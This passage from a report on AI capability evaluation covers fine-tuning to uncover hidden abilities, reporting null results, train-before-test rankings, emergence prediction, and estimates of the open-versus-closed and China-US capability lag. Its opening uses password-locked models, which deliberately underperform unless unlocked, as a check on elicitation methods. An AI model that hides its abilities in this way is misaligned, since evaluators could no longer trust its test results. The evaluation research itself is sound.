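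A method for finding hidden abilities should at least be able to unlock a password-locked model. If it fails, it has missed an ability the model certainly had, and its null results on other models deserve little weight. But this test may be easy, and natural failures may be harder to overcome, so the 90% success rate in the calculation at the start of this section can't be taken directly from experiments on locked models.

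### Reporting a null result

An evaluator who finds no gain from fine-tuning should first report the smallest gain the test could have detected. If the original and fine-tuned models each score about 50% on separate sets of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about seven points from chance alone, so a real improvement of five points could go undetected.

The report should then describe the training closely enough for readers to judge whether it would have worked. They need to know who or what produced the demonstrations, whether these covered the same task as the test, and how well the model learned to imitate them. Taylor and colleagues point out that demonstrations from another model may disrupt a reasoning model's own way of working, so a lower score after such training is not evidence that the ability is missing. For RL, readers need to know the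 initial success rate, how reliable the grading was, the number of steps, and any partial scores. The report should also state which actor and budget the evaluator meant to imitate.

Finally, the evaluator should run the same procedure on a locked model of similar size and report how much of the locked ability it recovered. If possible, the lock should cover only the task being evaluated, as Oak's did, since broad locks are easier to break by accident.

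For a useful null result, an evaluator might report that a named model still scored 22% after training on 500 expert demonstrations, followed by 2,000 steps of RL with automatic grading. The report would also say that the test could detect a five-point gain and that the same procedure recovered 90% of a locked ability in a similar model. The evaluator could conclude that a team with the same data, methods and budget would probably not get the model much above 22%. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the evaluator would also need reason to believe that the ability, if present, would be no harder to bring out than the locked one.

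## Using fine-tuning to compare models and predict stronger ones

Evaluators can learn more from fine-tuning if they give the same training to several models. If the models' scores differ mainly because some developers prepared their models better for the test, equal training should bring the scores closer together. If the models share a design and differ in scale, the results may also show how large a model must be to have an ability without fine-tuning. These comparisons require only models that the evaluator can train, but evaluators need several further assumptions to predict the abilities of a model that nobody outside its developer has tested.

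### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it any of the benchmark's questions, for example by adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data, or by trying several data mixtures and keeping the one that gives the best scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it teaches the model the kind of task and not the answers, and they consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. But it can make one model score higher than another that would do just as well with the same preparation.

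They measured the effect on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using MMLU's multiple-choice questions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such preparation around then. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted this formula to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

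Here A is the model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c, then rises at rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average accuracy gap between newer and older models with the same compute.

As released, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant, because the older models gained far more from the training. Some older models that had scored at chance level made double-digit improvements.

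Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether preparation could produce gaps of this size by fine-tuning a copy of each older model. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the same data removed the difference.

They also varied the question format. In the completion format, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. The table gives the gap between newer and older models, in percentage points, on MMLU and two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense).

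| | Completion format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models were better at choosing among listed options but did not clearly know more. Memorised answers probably don't explain this, since they should have helped in both formats.

Judging by the public scores, the best accuracy available at each level of compute seemed to have risen a great deal since November 2023. After equal training, the improvement was only about a sixth as large. Pythia, an older family of models, scored no better than chance as released, so its scores didn't show whether making Pythia larger would help. After equal training, its accuracy rose with compute in much the same way as that of the newer Qwen 1.5.

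The older models reached equal scores with this training, but 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model a good deal, so the result doesn't show that they already had the ability in latent form. The models also predate developers' heavy use of RL for reasoning, so the result doesn't show that more recent progress is mostly preparation.

The same kind of training can help explain a single low score. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered pretraining data to keep models ignorant of dangerous biology, and the models did poorly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge. The filter might also have removed multiple-choice questions, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format, so the researchers fine-tuned them on 98,764 multiple-choice items from MMLU's training set. Scores on general benchmarks did not consistently improve. The researchers concluded that the models were familiar enough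 with the format and that the low biology scores most likely reflected real ignorance.

### Train-before-test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this correction into a general method for comparing models. They give every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it, so the score measures what the model can achieve after adaptation. OpenAI's comparison of fine-tuned gpt-oss with untuned rivals lacked this control.

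They applied the method to 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they trained each model for five passes through up to 50,000 examples at three learning rates, then used a separate validation set to choose the best version. This gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models.

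Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that the benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, τ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after equal training. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after it, on average. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

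Benchmarks in the same subject had also ranked models differently before training. The τ between the two mathematics benchmarks was only 0.55, and it rose to 0.84 after training. An evaluator who picks a model for a mathematical task by its published score on a similar test may therefore pick the wrong one, even if the score is accurate.

After equal training, a single number per model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across the benchmarks, compared with 70% without that training. This number tends to rise with pretraining compute. An evaluator who has trained and tested a set of models on one task can therefore reasonably guess how they would rank on another, but even the best of the 61 models may fail the new task.

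Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, such as those where more than a fifth of the models did not improve. Rankings might agree less on tasks where training works poorly. Most of the benchmarks they kept are multiple-choice tests, so the agreement may not extend to long tasks such as breaking into a computer network. The method also needs models that outsiders can fine-tune, and some companies do not easily allow this.

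### Choosing the training data

Fine-tuning every model on the same data is still an unfair comparison if the data suit some models better than others. The data may also be a poor match for the test. MMLU tests general knowledge, for example, but its training set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions. The AIME mathematics competition has no official training set.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) measured how much the choice of fine-tuning data affects accuracy. They fine-tuned copies of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, each on 1,000 examples from one of four public datasets. The copies' accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. An evaluator who used only one of these datasets could have concluded that the model was incapable of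 higher accuracy when the data was the cause.

In March 2026, they proposed a version of train-before-test that needs one question with a known answer and no training set. It has two stages:

1. The model practises the one question by RL, which rewards it for answers that match the known one. This mainly teaches the format of the task.
2. The model answers each benchmark question 32 times, and RL rewards the most common answer. The training uses the benchmark's questions but not its answers.

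Majority voting works when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If it gives the right answer in 40% of attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 15%, the vote picks the right answer and training makes that answer more frequent. If the model makes the same mistake in half of its attempts, training reinforces the mistake. The method therefore mostly makes a model more consistent at what it can already do.

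With this method, the rank correlation between results on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Changing the one practice question moved MATH500 scores by less than 1%. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not simply adapted to the questions they were trained on. On GSM8K, with a very small model, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while the version with supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

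The method also works for specialised tasks that have no training set. In the MIMIC-CDM benchmark, a model diagnoses a patient from their history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports. Google's Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9%, worse than random guessing, and 42.3% after the training. Two of the larger Qwen3 models scored about as well as the doctors in an earlier study. These models date from 2025, so published scores can still badly understate what fairly recent models can do on unfamiliar tasks.

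The first stage can be essential. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up giving appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of its answers, because giving the same answer every time guarantees a majority. An evaluator who saw only its final accuracy of 25% could have concluded that it had little medical knowledge. Majority voting is also unsuitable for programming, because two correct programs may look different. The researchers have not tried the method on multi-step agent tasks.

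Wang and Heckel applied the method to the dispute over whether RL adds reasoning ability. According to published figures, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by about 27 points on average. After all the models received the same training, the lead almost disappeared. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that much of the gain from RL comes from better use of what the original model could already do. DeepSeek-R1-Distill learned from the outputs of a stronger model and kept its lead, which also fits their findings.

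But the gap may have shrunk partly because of differences in testing. The scores before training came from earlier papers, which may have used other prompts and settings. The new tests also limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length. In a similar comparison of Llama models on MATH500, the original model's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the fine-tuned version's fell from 50.0% to 46.3%.

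### How fine-tuning makes an ability appear earlier

Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. Small models score no better than chance on a task, but beyond some scale the score begins to rise. Since the small models all score about the same, someone who has only those models can't tell from their scores whether the next model will succeed.

Giving models the same fine-tuning changes the scale at which their scores begin to rise above chance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the older models they tested began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, roughly 23 times less. Pretraining compute alone then explained 95% of the variation in scores, compared with 63% before.

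*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses this shift to predict when an ability will appear in stronger models. If fine-tuning on 10,000 examples makes an ability appear in weak models, and fine-tuning on 1,000 makes it appear only in somewhat stronger ones, the trend may show which models will have the ability with just a few examples in the prompt.

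They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss, the average penalty, in nats, for poor predictions of the next token. A lower loss means a stronger model. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on the tasks, both before and after fine-tuning, so the loss could summarize the combined effect of size and training time.

A graph of score against loss is flat for weak models and then bends upwards. For a model with loss L, Snell and colleagues describe it with

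score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is the score at chance level, A is the steepness of the rise and E is the loss at which the rise begins. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, according to what they call the emergence law:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

The constants k, α and C come from the data (and C here is no longer compute). In words, more fine-tuning examples raise E, so that weaker models pass the threshold, but each added example matters less than the one before. The method has four steps:

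1. Collect versions of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. Each has a different loss, so one training run can replace many separate models.
2. Fine-tune each version on random subsets of the task data of various sizes. The most useful are the smallest subsets that still lift some version above chance, often a few hundred examples.
3. Choose the constants of both formulas together, so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the measured ones. Results from small subsets count for more.
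4. Set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, and read off E. This is the predicted loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

### A worked extrapolation

This illustration uses invented numbers. The test has four answer options, so B is 25%. The score rises by 100 points per nat, and the fitted law is E(D) = 0.005 · (ln D)² + 1.80. The strongest model available has a loss of 1.91.

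| Examples | Loss at which the ability appears | Score of the model with loss 1.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, by fine-tuning | 2.22 | 56% |
| 1,000, by fine-tuning | 2.04 | 38% |
| 300, by fine-tuning | 1.96 | 30% |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.81 | 25% (chance) |

The model's loss is therefore 0.10 nats too high for it to show the ability when prompted. If each doubling of pretraining compute lowers the loss by 0.05 nats around this level, a model with four times the compute should begin to show the ability.

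Snell and colleagues count a prediction as successful if it is within 0.1 nats of the true value. In this example, an error of that size equals two doublings of compute, so the ability might appear at once or only with 16 times the compute. The estimate also covers only the start of the rise, so a safety evaluator can't use it to predict when the model will reach 80%.

### How well the predictions held up

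Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open-weight models from 2023. They fitted the law to 3-billion-parameter versions, which scored near chance on all four test tasks, and compared its predictions with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The last column shows how much more compute the first successful model needed than the strongest model used in the earliest successful prediction.

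| Task | Error with all the data | How far ahead in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 nats | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 nats | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 0.064 nats | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.003 nats | 1.9 times |

The predictions were accurate with all the data but could fail badly with slightly less. When the researchers left out the strongest version of the model, the error on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, almost 20 doublings of compute in the illustration above. On MMLU, the prediction failed once they left out the three strongest versions. The error also depended on which examples were randomly chosen. On CommonsenseQA, one random set of subsets gave an error of 0.035 nats, and another set with subsets of the same sizes gave 1.557.

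The method also estimates its own uncertainty, but these estimates did not reveal the worst failures. In the CommonsenseQA prediction made without the strongest version, 95% of the method's plausible values were more than 0.85 nats from the true value. An evaluator making a real prediction would not know the true value, and so could not tell that the confident answer was wrong. One precaution is to repeat the fit with parts of the data left out, and to distrust the prediction if it changes a lot.

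The researchers compared several formulas on the same four tasks, so the results are not a fully independent test of the one they chose. They also tried the method on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, with Meta's LLaMA 2. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems when prompted. Using the chosen formula, they predicted that performance would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider range of 225 to 830 billion. Checking the prediction would require a much larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data.

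Changing how models are scored does not always make sudden emergence disappear. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that sudden emergence is an illusion caused by scoring, because accuracy gives a model no credit for coming close and so hides gradual progress. If so, a smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, would improve steadily, and the fine-tuning method would be unnecessary. But Snell and colleagues still saw a sudden rise on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a smoother measure, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same on MMLU with another.

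It is not clear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. On MMLU, Snell and colleagues got almost the full shift with LoRA, a method that restricts how much fine-tuning can change the weights, at its most restrictive setting. Putting more examples in the prompt had no meaningful effect. The small update hints that the ability was already latent in the weaker models, but Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning reveals it or speeds up a change that more pretraining would also bring.

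Even the best result predicted only about four times ahead in compute. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4, which spanned a 1,000-fold increase in compute but only covered tasks on which smaller models had already begun to improve. Once scores have begun to rise, an evaluator can extend the curve directly and has less need of the emergence law.

### Pretraining indicators as predictors

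Fine-tuning many models is expensive, so developers would like to predict the results from measurements made during pretraining. They usually use perplexity, which is calculated from the loss and is lower for better models.

Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and forum posts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining. The base models' ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning agreed closely with their ranking on the benchmarks afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78, which means that about 89% of pairs were in the same order. For models already trained to follow instructions by their developers, τ was only 0.51, because such training tends to raise benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

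Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, found nearly the opposite. They made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model by changing the pretraining objective, the data mixture, or how the data was filtered and labelled. They then fine-tuned the variants on common-sense reasoning and on answering questions, both with retrieved documents and from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, they tested whether a pretraining indicator correctly predicted which one would do better after fine-tuning.

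| Indicator | Correct pairs, across the three kinds of task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33–38% |
| Perplexity on missing pieces of text | 61–70% |
| Prompted score on questions with retrieved documents | 70–77% |
| A classifier trained to combine five indicators | 73–75% |

Ordinary perplexity did worse here than random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The two studies can both be right because they compared different kinds of models. Zhang and colleagues' models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and perplexity easily separates a very small model from a large one. Zeng and colleagues compared models of the same size. Some of their variants were trained to fill in gaps in text instead of predicting the next token, which probably worsened their ordinary perplexity but helped them in fine-tuning.

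The combined classifier still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. It was more accurate when the two variants performed very differently after fine-tuning, and its short lists usually included the best variants. This makes it useful to a developer choosing which of its own models to fine-tune. It helps outsiders much less, because all five indicators require running the model, and errors are most frequent when comparing similar models, such as closely matched models from rival companies.

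### Conditions for reaching an untested model

To apply the emergence law to a model that only its developer can test, an analyst needs to know the model's loss. Developers seldom publish this for unreleased models, so the analyst would have to estimate the model's compute from other evidence and convert that into a loss. In the illustration, a compute estimate that is off by a factor of three changes the loss by about 0.08 nats, which is most of the margin that Snell and colleagues allow. Losses measured on different text also aren't comparable. To compare two generations of OpenLLaMA with different pretraining data, Snell and colleagues had to measure the loss of both on a third set of text, which an analyst can't do without running the model.

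The untested model must also have similar pretraining data. The second generation of OpenLLaMA differed from the first only in its data, yet it began to succeed at MMLU and CommonsenseQA earlier, at a higher loss on the shared text. Snell and colleagues predicted this order for MMLU, but only after fitting a separate law to small models of each generation. A secret model may have learned from private documents or from exercises that its developer paid experts to write, and outsiders have no small version of it to fit a law to. The biology scores in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that filtering has the reverse effect, so a large secret model might lack an ability that an analyst would expect from its scale.

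Snell and colleagues warn that the law may not transfer to other network designs, which might have different abilities at the same loss. All their models were transformers, the standard design for language models, and differed meaningfully only in size and amount of pretraining. A developer that has found a more efficient design has a commercial reason to keep it secret.

They give the same warning about training methods such as distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's lasting lead in Wang and Heckel's tests is a reason to take the warning seriously, because the original model's pretraining would not have predicted that lead. RL after pretraining raises the same problem, because the law predicts when a base model will succeed with a few examples in its prompt, but an unreleased system may have had months of RL for the exact task in question.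 Snell and colleagues also expect that fine-tuning on one task may be less effective at making the ability appear earlier when the task combines many skills, as an agent's work does.

If any of these conditions fails, the prediction can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the secret model can do. Better data or training would make the ability appear earlier than the law predicts, while filtered data could delay or prevent it.

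The conditions are most likely to hold for the next, slightly larger model in a family whose earlier models are already published. If the developer keeps the same design, data mixture and training method and uses three times the compute, an analyst could fit the law to the published models and predict whether the new one will begin to succeed at a task. The analyst can't learn from fine-tuning the older models whether the developer has trained the new one or changed the method.

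## Measuring the lag between groups of released models

Analysts who can't test a model often rely on a rule of thumb, such as "Chinese models are eight months behind American ones." The lag is the time one group of models takes to reach a capability level after another group has reached it. Important policy arguments depend on its size. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that the lead of US companies over authoritarian regimes limits how far democracies can slow AI development. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

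Evaluators infer the lag in months from test scores. They put the models' scores on a common scale, then look up when the leading group first reached the trailing group's current level. Their choices in these steps can change the estimate by several months.

### From test results to a common scale

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an estimate of this kind in May 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released that April, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

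CAISI combined the results using a version of item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities, because the difficulty cancels out. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fitted its results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of the five domains.

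On CAISI's scale, every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a given task by three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28 points. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. What this means for success rates depends on the difficulty of the task:

| GPT-5.5's success rate | GPT-5.5's odds | DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds | DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate |
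|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 7.9 | 89% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.72 | 42% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.08 | 7% |

Averaging over a whole benchmark makes the gap look smaller. On each of the three tasks in the table, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 12.5 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Their average scores are 80% and 46%, which differ by a factor of only 4.6 in odds. CAISI's actual scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, were similar, at 79% and 46%.

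### From the scale to months

DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models over time and found that the American line tends to lead by about eight months.

This lag is the age of the American model that DeepSeek has matched, which can differ from the time DeepSeek will need to match today's best American model. Suppose the leaders gain 50 points a month, the followers gain 40, and the gap is 400 points. The followers are where the leaders were eight months ago, but they will take ten months to reach the leaders' present level.

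### Two months or eight

CAISI also looked at the scores in DeepSeek's own technical report. By those scores, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. But DeepSeek conceded a longer lag in the same report, about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

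The estimates of two and eight months differ mainly because they use different tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on GPQA Diamond, and its own results on well-known public benchmarks also put V4 Pro close to Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
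| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro trails by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each the only test in their domain, and PortBench is one of two in software. If CAISI applied its equal weighting of domains to these nine benchmarks, these three carry half the weight in V4 Pro's overall score.

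One possible explanation is that DeepSeek prepared its model for public benchmarks, or that some answers leaked into its training data. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, and outsiders have had only limited access to the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so neither preparation nor leaked answers would have helped much on those two tests. But V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI doesn't list among its held-out tests. The model may instead be weaker at cybersecurity and long tasks than at mathematics. New mathematics problems would help separate these explanations, since V4 Pro's high mathematics scores all come from competitions held in 2024 and 2025.

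Chinese developers have a strong incentive to do well on public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that scores on aggregators such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index directly affect the share price of Z.AI, which makes the GLM models.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also disputes the finding that the gap is widening, because the distance between American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index has stayed roughly constant. CAISI's earlier publications give some grounds for suspecting a political agenda. CAISI published its September 2025 evaluation of three older DeepSeek models with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

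CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. If so, V4 Pro's poor results on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench can't be why CAISI chose them. But committing in advance doesn't show that the five domains are the right ones or that they should be weighted equally. A suite with more mathematics and no abstract reasoning would probably have given a shorter lag, even if CAISI had committed to it just as early. Outsiders also can't reproduce the PortBench result, because the benchmark is kept secret to prevent contamination.

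Eight months is still the better estimate for unfamiliar tasks, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report and CAISI included tests that no developer could practise on. The claim that the gap is widening is weaker, because it depends on the slopes of two lines fitted to a few leading models.

A single lag can also mislead when a model's abilities are uneven. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single measure of the gap hides which capabilities the models have. V4 Pro nearly equals GPT-5.5 in mathematics, where both are close to the maximum score, but solves less than half as many of the cybersecurity challenges. Someone preparing for cyberattacks needs the lag in cybersecurity, which the average over five domains does not provide.

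### Open against closed models in cybersecurity

In July 2026, AISI measured the lag between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of the newer range come from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. On one called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the ranges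 as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and notes that a stalled attack may reflect poor planning over long tasks rather than a lack of hacking skill.

DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the four-to-seven-month range only on short cyber tasks, where it matched a model five months older. On The Last Ones, a long cyber task, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the leading cyber model even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag there is more than seven months. In CAISI's average over five domains, the lag is eight months.

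AISI also warns that these results do not predict when open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that represented unusually large advances in cybersecurity in April 2026. GLM-5.2 caught up with a model that predates those advances.

### Epoch AI's estimate and how it counts months

Epoch AI's index also uses item response theory, but it assigns a difficulty to each benchmark (*Methodology*), whereas CAISI assigns one to each task. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index.

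For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores at random and re-estimated both models' capabilities. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient because a model can pass it just by having a very uncertain score. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

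Epoch and CAISI also count the lag from different starting dates. Suppose a closed model comes out on 1 August and leads until 15 November, and an open-weight model matches it on the following 1 April. The lag is eight months if counted from the closed model's release, but four and a half if counted from the last day it led, as Epoch does. Epoch's averaging has the opposite effect, lengthening its estimate, because it covers every day, including those just before a new open-weight release, when the lag is longest. CAISI and AISI compare release dates, so they measure the lag just after the trailing group releases a model, when it is shortest. Because the methods differ, subtracting one of these estimates from another doesn't give a reliable measure of change over time.

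Epoch warns that its figure may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. An analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time from when the first closed model passed a given score to when the first open-weight model did, usually using scores five percentage points apart. In mid-2026, this lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

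The private figure may be somewhat too high. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions away from the developer, and faulty hosting can lower an open-weight model's score. Some developers of closed models have also had access to material from tests that count as private, which could have raised their scores early. Many of the older public scores come from the developers themselves. Even so, CAISI found a similar split for V4 Pro, with an estimated lag of about two months on public tests and eight months on a suite that included private ones.

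### Open against closed is not China against the United States

The estimates so far compare different groups:

| Estimate | Trailing group | Leading group | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese models | US models | Five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight | Closed | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open-weight | Closed | Many benchmarks | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
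| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, public | Open-weight | Closed | Several | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, private | Open-weight | Closed | Several | 8–10 months |

In 2026, the strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, so comparing open with closed models gives similar results to comparing Chinese with American models. In the past, the results sometimes differed. The groups also don't match exactly, since OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 are American open-weight models, and Alibaba, a Chinese company, has offered Qwen3-Max only as a service.

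Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In a separate comparison by country, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Part of the difference is probably due to American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which led the open-weight group in the earlier years. They shortened the open-weight lag but not China's. Using the three-month figure for China would therefore underestimate its average lag in that period by more than half.

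Defenders can use the open-weight lag to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a given capability without safeguards. The national lag is more relevant to export controls and to Amodei's argument about slowing down, although it too covers only what each country's companies have released.

### Kimi K3 and later estimates

A developer's tests and independent ones can give widely different results, as they did for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

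The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested K3's cyber abilities within days of its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) finds K3 well below the leading American models and above GLM-5.2. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far it gets towards a working attack.

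| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws used to run code of the attacker's choice | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers can't use those versions.

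The institutes did not convert these results into months. Their overall cyber score for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those of the other models. (They put 400 points on the scale at ten times the odds. If CAISI used the same scale for V4 Pro, the rounded "three times per 200 points" slightly understates the gap with GPT-5.5, which would be about 14 times the odds instead of 12.5.)

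One group of models can be far less capable than another but only a short time behind it, if the leaders have just improved quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve anything on its CyScenarioBench. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and K3 reached the same threshold that summer, about half a year later at most. By then, the best closed models had moved well ahead. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimates that K3 is at least four months behind overall, and more likely six, and adds that each month now contains more progress than before.

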